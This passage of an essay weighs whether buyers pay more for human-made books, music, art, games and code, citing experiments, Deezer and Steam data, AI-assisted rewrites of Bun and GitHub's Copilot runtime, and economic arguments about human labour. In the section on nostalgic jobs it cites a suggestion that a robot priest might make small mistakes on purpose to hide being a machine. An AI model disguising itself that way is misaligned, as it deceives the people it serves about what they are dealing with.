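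Averages may also hide a group of committed buyers. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but AI enthusiasts were not. A minority who pay more could support some writers even if the average reader doesn't care. However, a label can affect only the people who notice it, and one in seven of the 300 people originally recruited couldn't correctly recall the author line a few minutes after seeing it.

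### Songs and pictures

*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs, some human-made and some AI-generated. The researchers told only some listeners where each song came from. On average, listeners were more likely to want to hear the AI songs again. Disclosure made them less likely to want this and lowered the amount they would pay to listen, mainly among people listening to pop. In another experiment that year, which used only dance music, telling listeners that songs were AI-generated did not lower their ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

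Friedrichsen and colleagues don't give sample sizes or prices in this account, so it is hard to tell how large the premium was or whether the labelled AI songs fell below the human ones. The difference between genres fits other research. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with very mixed results, including one in which listeners liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them. People may expect a pop ballad or a string quartet to express a person's feelings, and care less whether a person made a dance track that already sounds electronic.

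Older studies found much larger effects. In one experiment cited by *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners who didn't know the origin of each song chose AI music two thirds of the time, while those who did rated the human music 80 per cent higher. Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised their valuations only when they saw it next to an AI label.

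This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Abel and Johnson's participants saw one story with one label, whereas a survey question about paying more for human work has people compare it with AI work, which encourages them to take a position. If the premium depends on comparison, it will be larger in a shop with separate shelves for human and AI books than in one that sells only human books or doesn't distinguish between them.

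*Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that when pictures are unlabelled, people tend to credit the ones they like to a human artist, whatever their real source. This tendency was just as strong among respondents who looked for technical mistakes, the most common strategy, though the test excluded AI pictures with obvious defects. The study has no data on purchases, but if buyers behave the same way, many who want to support human artists will pay for AI pictures by mistake, and the premium for human origin will go to the most attractive pictures, whether or not a human made them.

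*Creative destruction* (2026), a market experiment with games, provides stronger evidence against a premium for human origin. Buyers still preferred the AI products after learning that no human had helped make them.

### Half the uploads, 2 per cent of the streams

People's choices in real markets should be better evidence than their choices with a 50-cent bonus. The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French music streaming service. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In April, the share was 44 per cent (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026).

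Yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone used bots to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

These figures are a poor test of whether listeners prefer human music. Deezer removes all the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and keeps them off its editors' playlists. Listeners will rarely come across one without searching for it, so the low number of plays partly reflects Deezer's own policy.

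Comparing uploads with streams is also misleading because uploads are all new, while streams are spread over decades of music, including the most famous songs ever recorded. Suppose, for illustration, that tracks uploaded in the past two years received 4 per cent of all streams. If half of those tracks were AI-generated and received 2 per cent of all streams, they would be doing as well as the new human-made ones. A fair test would compare AI tracks with songs by unknown human musicians uploaded on the same day and given the same promotion.

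Many uploaders are trying to collect royalties rather than please listeners. Streaming services divide royalties by each track's share of streams, so, as Friedrichsen and colleagues point out, a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million. When a track costs almost nothing to make, uploading thousands of bad ones can be profitable, especially if bots stream them. The huge number of uploads mainly shows how cheap AI music is to make.

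Listeners' collections suggest that they are less careful to avoid AI music than the streaming figures imply. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, up from 43 per cent in June (Deezer, 2026). In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such music. If the 57 and 74 per cent figures applied to the same people, at least 31 per cent would have AI tracks without knowing it.

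A library needs only one such track among hundreds to count, and people who switch services may not be typical. But listeners saved those tracks, or playlists that included them, and most probably didn't know they were AI-generated. In a blind test of two AI songs and one human song for the previous year's survey, 97 per cent of people failed to tell which were which. If they had to classify each song separately, random guessing would have produced a perfect score one time in eight. A success rate of 3 per cent would then be well below chance, meaning that the AI songs misled people, unless many declined to guess.

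People's stated preferences are much more definite. In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent agreed that services should clearly label AI music, and 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. However, in a survey by the data company Luminate, reported in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), about a third of people were indifferent to AI music, although some others had turned against it over the previous months.

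Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that hides AI music from search results. The number of people who use it will be more informative than another survey, but imperfect because many users never change their settings. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its detection technology to other companies.

Even a fair count of streams couldn't show how much more people would pay for human music, because subscribers pay the same each month whatever they listen to. A preference for human music can affect how royalties are divided, but not the price of a song. Friedrichsen and colleagues put streaming revenue from recorded music at $20.4 billion in 2024, of which about 70 per cent went to artists and their labels. If AI tracks everywhere earned royalties on 2 per cent of streams, they would take about $290 million a year from the artists' and labels'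 share. Deezer withholds payment for streams it identifies as fraudulent, which should make the real loss smaller.

### Art and books on sale

In art, where each work has its own price, a few buyers have paid a great deal for a work because AI made it. A painting by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot, sold for $1.08 million in 2024, according to Columbia Business School. Early the next year, Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art (van Heerden, 2025, *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*). Artists objected that companies had trained AI systems on their work without permission.

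Auction sales of robots' paintings are poor evidence about ordinary pictures. A robot's painting is a rare novelty with a well-documented history, so it has much of what makes an old watch valuable to a collector. Common AI-generated illustrations lack these qualities. Auctions can show that AI authorship doesn't make a work worthless, but they are little help in predicting whether a company will pay extra for a human-made picture for its website.

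Some publishers act as though human authorship matters a great deal. In March 2026 Hachette, one of the largest, withdrew a horror novel over concerns that AI had helped to write it. The decision may reflect fear of reviewers, authors or lawyers as much as any expected loss of sales. Online retailers have begun to require labels on AI-generated books, but when Abel and Johnson wrote in January 2025, nobody had studied whether the labels affected sales.

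### Certifying a human author

People can pay a premium for human work only if they can identify it. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. In March 2026 it opened the scheme to non-members with books published in the United States. By then, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles.

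The Authors Guild certifies a book only if a human wrote the text, but the author may use AI to check spelling and grammar, brainstorm or do research (*Human Authored Certification*). To get the certification, the author registers the book, accepts a licence and pays $10, which the Guild waives for members. The Guild lists certified books in a public database, so readers can check whether a book with the logo on its cover is registered.

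The Authors Guild tells applicants that it uses an online service called Veriff to confirm that the person making the promise is using their real name. This check doesn't establish how the person wrote the book. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, notes that schemes like this, including one from Britain's Society of Authors, rely on the author's own declaration rather than on forensic analysis of the text.

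An author could therefore get the logo by proving their identity, paying $10 and signing a false statement. Even without lying, an author could let AI suggest the plot and characters, which probably counts as brainstorming, and still qualify by writing every sentence. Many readers would consider such a book less human than the logo implies.

The identity check still makes it harder for one person to register hundreds of AI-written books under invented names, and an author who lies risks their real reputation. The Guild also promises to act against people who misuse the mark. But catching them will usually require a confession, a careless mistake in the text or a witness, and there is no witness if the writer works alone.

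Music services take the opposite approach and look for signs of AI in the finished work. Deezer claims that its software identifies fully AI-generated tracks with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If Deezer receives about as many human tracks as AI ones and the software makes mistakes equally often with both, it would wrongly label about 180 human tracks a day as AI, which could seriously harm their musicians.

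Detection software also has to keep up with new AI models. Deezer says that its software can learn to detect the output of almost any music generator if it has examples, and that it has made progress on detecting AI music without them. A musician could try to avoid the label by using AI for the tune and the lyrics and then recording the song with a band. A missing Deezer label means only that the software hasn't identified the track as fully AI-generated. In the Ipsos survey, most people wanted labels on AI-assisted music too, which is much harder to define. While 45 per cent considered it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, 54 per cent objected to using it to make a full track with little human involvement.

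### Why a watch is easier to check

A dealer who doubts that a Patek Philippe is genuine can open the case, compare the parts with those of a real one and ask the company to check the serial number against its archive. A forger has to make every visible part convincing, and has to repeat that work for each watch. A novel offers much less to examine, because the same words could come from a writer or a chatbot, and a false claim of authorship takes no extra work to repeat on every copy.

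But those checks mostly establish which company made the watch. Buyers often have to trust the maker about how much of the work was done by hand, just as readers do. The number of watches sold provides a rough check, because a workshop that claims to spend 6,000 hours on each watch cannot sell thousands of them a year. The same check would cast suspicion on a novelist who published a book every week, but it would miss one who used AI to write a single book a year.

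Schreier advises craftsmen to show customers the process through videos and detailed descriptions, rather than just label the product "handmade". Writers and illustrators can keep drafts and sketches, or record themselves at work. This is better than a bare promise, but AI can also produce plausible drafts, and few readers will watch recordings of a book being written. Painters who sell physical canvases have a stronger case, because buyers can examine the paint and visit the studio. Musicians can perform live, which proves that they can play a song but not that they wrote it.

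## Handwritten software: whether the precedent carries over

Readers and listeners may pay extra for a book or a song because a person made it, though the evidence is mixed. Some programmers hope that customers will feel the same way about code. If we use watches as the precedent, their argument goes like this:

1. AI makes working code cheap, as quartz made accurate timekeeping cheap.
2. After quartz, a minority of buyers still paid more for watches made the older way.
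3. So a minority of buyers will pay more for handwritten code, meaning code that a person wrote without AI generating it.

The facts about watches are correct, and AI has made code much cheaper. But people who buy software mostly have different reasons from people who buy watches, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### What code costs in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains why he wanted to replace most of its code. He had written Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. Bun's programmers kept making small mistakes that caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated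 that three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to translate them.

In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for errors, and another corrected them. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. None of the code ran at first, so Claude worked through the compiler's error messages and then through Bun's own tests, which make about a million separate checks. Sumner merged the new version once it had passed them all on every type of computer Bun supports.

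The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents for each line of the original. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, three would have cost four and a half times as much and taken 33 times as long. On those figures, AI would have cut the cost by nearly 80 per cent, close to the 89 per cent by which Japanese companies cut the cost of a quartz watch between 1973 and 1980. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had early access to a new model and some interest in the result. His estimate for doing the work by hand is also a guess.

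GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agents was larger and slower. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that it took three and a half months and produced over 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, estimated that it used about $120,000 of AI and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

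That bill leaves out some of the labour. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates wrote the code connecting the project to other products and reviewed his work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to a program.

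Rewrites are also unusually easy for AI. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification, so an agent can check whether the new one does the same thing. With a new product, somebody still has to work out what it should do.

### More code, but not as much more software

Ordinary programming has changed less dramatically. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of its pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer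 started using AI and kept rising with practice, to about one and a half times its earlier level. The gain was largest in newer projects and very small in old ones.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and the rate of fixes after merging stayed flat. This is fairly good evidence that the code worked, but weaker evidence that it was well made, because each reviewer now had twice as many pull requests to check and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Other research that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Some studies found that AI makes code harder to maintain, while a controlled experiment found no added difficulty when other developers later changed code written with AI's help.

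*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The adopters' gains were smaller on measures further removed from typing code.

| Output per developer | Multiple of what it would have been without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
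| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code X and human effort H matter equally, the output of one stage is

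(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both equal 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would cap the gain.

A quartz crystal solved nearly the whole problem of keeping time, whereas AI has so far cut the cost of writing code much more than the cost of finished software. Both sets of data end in the first half of 2026, and agents have been taking over more of the later stages of development, so the limit on savings will probably rise. Code is already cheap enough that a company would need a reason to have all of it written by hand.

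### Telling handwritten code apart

Someone who wears a Nautilus can expect other enthusiasts to recognise it, but people who use a program hardly ever see its code. In June 2026 Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, its programming tool. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed", although its users are largely programmers, who should be more interested than most people in how a program is made. To confirm the change, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had to search the program file for a version number. He found the number of a version not yet on general release, which supported Sumner's account but did not show who or what had written the code.

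Sumner tried to change as little as possible that users could see, so their silence doesn't prove they wouldn't have cared about a label. A company could advertise its code as handwritten, but its customers would mostly have to take its word for it, as readers do with certified books, because most commercial software comes without its source code. An expert with the source could examine its style and change history, but an AI agent can also write tidy code and save it in small steps. He et al. had a company's full record of pull requests and still relied on the company's own labels to tell which ones AI had written.

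It is also hard to say what counts as handwritten. A programmer might write every line and ask AI to look for bugs, or design the whole program and let AI type it. Customers who cared about human work might reasonably disagree about which to prefer.

### Scarcity when a copy costs nothing

A watchmaker who spends a thousand hours on a watch has to spend another thousand on the next one. A program has to be written only once, and the seller can then copy it for every customer at almost no cost. Other people can therefore have the same handwritten program as the buyer, unless the seller limits the number of copies. That scarcity would be artificial, much like that of the steel Nautilus, but the owner would have no visible object to show off.

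Free copying gives the hand-coder one advantage. Suppose a program costs $600,000 more to write by hand than with AI. The seller could recover that by charging $6 more to each of 100,000 customers, or $30,000 more to each of 20. Handwritten software for a large market could therefore survive on a premium too small for most customers to think about, whereas a hand-cut watch always has to be expensive. But because copying is free, extra sales also create very little extra work for programmers.

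The premium has to keep covering the difference, though, because almost every program continues to need new features, as well as updates to keep it working as phones, browsers and other programs change.

### Staying good enough

A mechanical watch that was accurate enough in 1980 is still accurate enough today, because the length of a minute hasn't changed. Software has no such fixed standard. If a rival using AI can improve its product one and a half times as fast, a handwritten program that is good enough this year may look neglected in three years, unless its users don't want it to change.

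Security makes this more serious, because attackers look for new weaknesses in old programs. Bun shows how writing code by hand can be the less safe choice. Its programmers wrote most of the original by hand and tested it constantly, but they kept finding errors in which the program used memory it had already released. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors. The Rust compiler rules out many of them, and AI made it affordable to move to Rust.

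Sumner lists 19 known regressions in the new version, things that used to work and stopped working, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Since the merge, Bun's team has done 11 rounds of security review with AI and set up automatic tests that feed unusual input to parts of the program. After 100 billion runs, these tests had led to only about 15 fixes. All this is evidence for Rust and for thorough checking at least as much as for AI authorship, because the rewrite changed the language as well as the author.

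A programmer who writes by hand can use the same checks. They would probably keep a well-run handwritten program secure, but the software would no longer be made without AI. A programmer who refused AI even for checking would be asking customers to accept more security risk, which buyers of a slow watch don't have to do.

### An object or a result

People can enjoy owning a mechanical watch for its own sake, but most people who pay for software want their invoices sent or their photographs stored, and would be happy never to think about the program. In *The Death of the Software Craftsman*, Copeland (2026), a professional programmer for thirty years, says that non-programmers "just care about outcomes", not the techniques programmers argue over, and couldn't recognise good construction if they saw it.

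Lack of demand for handwritten software seems to me a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of verifying it, because even a perfect certificate would be worth nothing to a customer who didn't care how the software was written. Exceptions are most likely where people enjoy the software itself or are really paying for the person who makes it.

### Video games

Games look like the most promising case, since people buy them for pleasure and often admire the people who make them. Since January 2024, Steam, the largest store for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz checked all 53,597 games released there between July 2023 and July 2026 and found that about one in three new games now carries a disclosure. Releases without one have also grown, from about 1,030 a month to 1,320.

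But the disclosure doesn't show who wrote the code. In January 2026 Steam's owner, Valve, narrowed the rule to AI content "consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise*. Coding assistants are exempt. A studio could sell a game without a disclosure if AI wrote all the code but people made the art, sound and text.

Some players want to know whether developers used AI to write a game's code. GameDiscoverCo's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* draws on a survey of committed Steam users in the summer of 2026. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* reports that 56 per cent of about 3,800 respondents wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools. But wanting a label is very different from paying for handwritten software. WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content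 in Steam games* gives the answers on AI content in general: 43 per cent had no problem with it, 26 per cent were neutral, 23 per cent were not too pleased, and 8 per cent would never buy such a game.

Sales suggest a larger penalty than those answers do. *AI in Games*, by the analysts Game Oracle, covers nearly 10,000 paid games released between January and October 2025. It counts the reviews each game received in its first month, because Steam doesn't publish sales. Games that disclosed AI averaged four reviews, compared with seven for the others, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* puts the reduction at around 53 per cent. Game Oracle allowed for genre, release date, publisher and the developer's experience, and found that the penalty was largest for accomplished developers and that AI made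 no difference to low-quality games.

The census by fragwyz supports the same conclusion. Games with an AI disclosure were only 55 per cent as likely as other games launched in the same month to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, and this figure hadn't improved in two years. But games with disclosures may also be cheaper or more carelessly made, which would hurt their sales whatever players thought of AI. When fragwyz read the disclosures of 400 failed games and 138 successful ones, 72 per cent of the failures mentioned AI pictures, compared with 57 per cent of the successes. The successes were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation. Neither study can fully separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad art.

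Even if the whole gap came from dislike of AI, it wouldn't pay for much human work on most games. By fragwyz's estimate, the median game that gets any reviews earns about $300, and doubling that would buy very little of an artist's time. The top 1 per cent of games take about 94 per cent of the revenue, so only a likely hit has much to gain from avoiding AI, and some hits have used it anyway. Game Oracle says The Finals used AI extensively and was hugely successful. The developer of Arc Raiders, another hit, called the backlash against AI "sensational" after getting caught up in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026).

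The best-known dispute was also about pictures. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 because its studio had used AI-generated art during development, although the studio had already replaced the AI images in the released game. Millions of people had bought the game by the time the prizes were withdrawn. Some small studios now put "no gen AI" seals on their store pages, but nobody checks whether they are true.

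In *Do Our Opinions of Generative AI in Games Really Matter?*, a game maker describes the response to using AI music in a competition. All 33 comments on the music were positive, though five people were unhappy that AI had made it. The writer expects games made without AI to survive as something like farmers' market food, and doubts that most players care. That market could well exist, with customers paying for the artists' taste and for the knowledge that people made what they see and hear. So far, though, there is no sign of players paying for handwritten code.

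### Open-source projects that refuse AI

Volunteers write much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. The clearest examples of people insisting on handwritten code are the few projects that have banned AI contributions, including the operating system Gentoo in 2024 and QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, in 2025. Most projects with a policy are more permissive. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility.

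QEMU's developers worried that contributors couldn't vouch for the legal origin of AI-generated code, and Gentoo's objections included copyright, quality and ethics. These motives have little to do with luxury. Projects also have to protect their reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human code. That increase is small, and the greater burden is probably the number of contributions, since a person can now generate one in minutes that may take a volunteer an evening to review.

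A ban is hard to enforce against a contributor who lies, but it gives reviewers a simple reason to turn work away. These projects mainly want contributors who understand their changes and can answer for them. Their users pay nothing either way, and there is little reason to think many choose Gentoo because people typed it. These projects may preserve the craft for a long time without creating a market for it, because their programmers are willing to work unpaid.

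### Small personal apps

Cheap code also lets people make programs that no company would have bothered to write, such as an app for one family's recipes. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people haven't discovered them.

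An app with three users may be what its maker wanted, so these figures are little help in judging whether personal apps are worth having. They do suggest that strangers aren't paying much for them. The maker values how well the app fits, which depends on taste and knowing what the family needs, and AI provides that fit without handwritten code. A programmer may still write such an app by hand because they enjoy the work, as people knit jumpers that cost more than shop-bought ones.

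A small developer who sells a beautifully designed app to thousands of people is in a stronger position. Its customers pay for somebody's judgement about what to include and leave out. They can see that judgement on the screen, and it doesn't depend on who typed the code.

### Paying a person to answer for the code

Copeland compares the future of hand-coding to handmade furniture, which few people own but anyone can still commission. He expects some demand for software built to a higher standard than AI reaches, and for real programmers who charge a high price to find what went wrong in a program that AI wrote badly.

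A business that commissions software from someone it trusts is buying accountability. If the payroll system fails, the business wants a person who will understand the problem and fix it. That accountability is valuable, but it doesn't require the person to have written the code by hand, just as an architect can take responsibility for drawings made with a computer. A programmer who used AI could make the same promise and charge less, so the hand-coder would need some way to make the promise more believable.

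Understanding is the best candidate. Somebody who has written a program line by line usually knows how it works, while somebody who has supervised agents may not. One section of Jovanović's account of GitHub's rewrite is titled "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust". If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour, reading them all would take 2,000 hours and cost $200,000, well over the $120,000 that GitHub spent on having AI write them. The saving therefore depends partly on nobody reading all the code.

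A client might sensibly pay for someone to have read all the code in a hospital system or a train's brakes. Writing the code by hand is one way to ensure this, though paying someone to read AI-written code would work almost as well, and shorter programs would also help. Programmers can charge for handwritten code as evidence that someone understands it, as long as clients believe that human understanding makes the software more reliable.

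### What programmers disagree about

Programmers are divided over whether that belief will last. In October 2025 the AI teaching and research group fast.ai published a conversation about software craftsmanship between its co-founder Jeremy Howard and Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift. Lattner argued that software that has to last for years needs people who understand its design, and that programmers who hand too much of their thinking to AI may never develop that understanding. If he is right, customers will eventually pay for craft even if they don't care about it, because software made without it will break.

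Copeland accepts that every technique for writing good code exists so that a person can understand a system well enough to change it safely. But he imagines a tool that takes any program and a description of a change, and returns the changed program. With such a tool, the quality of the code would stop mattering, and few people would need to understand it. He thinks AI already works like this in some cases. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot support his view, but the small gains that He and colleagues found in old projects suggest that AI could not yet do this for every program, at least in early 2026.

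Copeland sees three options for programmers. They can refuse AI and eventually leave the profession, adopt it completely, or become artisans who do what it can't. Even the artisans would have to keep using AI to know where it falls short, because that keeps changing. They would have to find new work each time the tools improve, which makes their position much less secure than Philippe Dufour's. His customers never wanted his hand finishing for accuracy, so no improvement in quartz watches can make it obsolete.

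Other programmers are mourning the work itself. Nolan Lawson's essay, which Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *We mourn our craft* (2026) reproduces, compares code to clay in a sculptor's hands and predicts that his will be "the last generation to code by hand". In the part that Conffab's *We mourn our craft* (2026) quotes, he complains that programmers now do the job of airport security staff, checking that AI hasn't put anything dangerous into the product. The loss he describes is real, but it is a loss to programmers, and he doesn't mention any customers who will miss handwritten code.

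Some of his colleagues think typing code was never the important part of the work. Willison quotes Kellan Elliott-McCrea, who says that his generation came to technology for the feeling of agency and that nobody was drawn to the early web by the beauty of the programming language Perl. David Abram, whom Willison also quotes, says the hard parts were always understanding systems and knowing what should exist. Abram wrote in March 2026 that AI couldn't solve problems such as debugging, which already looks too confident, since Claude fixed hundreds of failing test files for Bun two months later. Carson Gross, in another passage Willison quotes, makes a more durable argument that programming is about solving problems and controlling complexity, and that those skills will stay valuable. All three defend the programmer's judgement, which clients can pay for without paying for handwritten code.

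Hanselman (2026), in *Is the craft dead?*, still sees value in taste and craftsmanship, but compares AI to the move from assembly language to C. Programmers once wrote a processor's instructions almost one by one. Most stopped after compilers began producing those instructions from programs in simpler languages. This is a closer precedent than watches because it involved the same product and the same kind of customer. People still write assembly by hand in places such as video software, where it can run faster, and a few do it for fun, but customers never came to value spreadsheet programs for being written that way. However, a compiler only translates a program that a person has designed, while an AI agent may also design it, so clients now have more reason to care whether a person was in charge.

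## How many people human-made goods could employ

A programmer whose customers don't care who wrote the code could still earn a living in another trade, if the money people save on software goes to something they want a person to make or do. Several economists expect spending to shift this way across the economy. If they are right, the decline of a single craft matters much less.

### From cheap goods to human work

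They argue that automation makes goods cheaper, so people become richer and spend a growing share of their money on things machines can't supply. One of those things is the involvement of another person, so they conclude that some paid work will remain however good the machines get.

The economist Alex Imas gives the fullest version of this argument in *What will be scarce?*. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a person's involvement adds to the value, which includes teachers, nurses and hotel staff as well as artists and craftsmen. His evidence for the early steps of the argument is mostly historical. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites research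 by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 per cent of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Today the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

The step to human involvement is harder to support. Technical limits are a poor basis for it because technology has repeatedly done what experts said only people could do, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* points out. The argument has to rest on people preferring a human even when a machine could do the job.

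Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call work that survives for this reason "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay. They are doubtful that these conditions will hold, and suggest that a robot priest, for example, might make small mistakes on purpose to hide that it is a machine.

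Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, attribute the preference to status. They imagine a machine that gives everyone any product for free. Expensive shoes would no longer impress anybody, so people who wanted to stand out would look for something else. Goods and services that take up other people's time would still be scarce, because each person has only 24 hours in a day.

Imas has run experiments on a similar motive. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. In an auction of art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and an AI-generated one by 21 per cent. This suggests that human work has an advantage as an exclusive good. But an artist who sells only one copy of each print has to recover the whole cost of making it from one buyer, and most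 buyers can't afford that.

### Baumol's cost disease

The cost of human work also tends to rise as machines improve, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baumol (1967) explained it in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* with a model of two sectors. Suppose some workers make lamps and others give music lessons. Each can make one lamp or give one lesson a day, so a lesson costs the same as a lamp. Then automation lets a worker make ten lamps a day. Lamp factories can now pay ten times as much in lamps, and music schools have to match them or lose their teachers. A lesson therefore costs ten lamps, though the teachers teach as they did before.

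A day's pay still buys one lesson, so lessons are no less affordable than they were. But the same pay now buys ten lamps, and some people will prefer the lamps. How many depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how readily buyers switch to lamps when lessons become relatively more expensive. If people start by spending equally on both and lamp-making becomes g times as productive, then

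teachers ÷ lamp makers = g^(1 − σ)

With g equal to 10, the workers end up as follows.

| What buyers do | σ | Teachers | Lamp makers | Lessons a day | Lamps a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one lesson for every lamp, whatever the price | 0 | 91 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| Go on spending half their money on each | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Switch readily to lamps | 2 | 9 | 91 | 9 | 909 |

The same improvement in lamp-making can move nearly everyone into teaching or nearly everyone out of it, and Baumol saw examples of both patterns. American families kept paying for college as it grew more expensive, so higher education took a rising share of income. But by 1967, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes had already shrunk to a small luxury trade. He had heard that companies kept making fine pottery for prestige, though it earned them little and most of their profit came from mass production.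 He expected amateurs to take over much of the work that professionals could no longer sell.

The formula leaves out the effect Imas relies on most. If people want more lessons simply because they are richer, the number of teachers will be higher than in the table at any value of σ. But in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas admitted that economists don't have the data on how demand responds. He wants researchers to ask people, task by task, how much they would pay to keep a human involved. Until researchers do this on a large scale, nobody can say which row of the table best describes human-made goods.

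Full automation would also stop factory wages from raising teachers' pay. Music schools have to match those wages because they hire from the same pool of workers. If machines make lamps without any workers, schools no longer have to compete with the factories, and teachers earn only what people will pay for lessons. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all the work needed for growth. In this model, some other work may stay exclusively human, but wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

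### What else there will be to buy

The economist Philip Trammell accepts that even a mild preference for human work could keep it valuable, if machines only made more of the same goods. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he argues that they will also invent new ones. One of his formulas for a person's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

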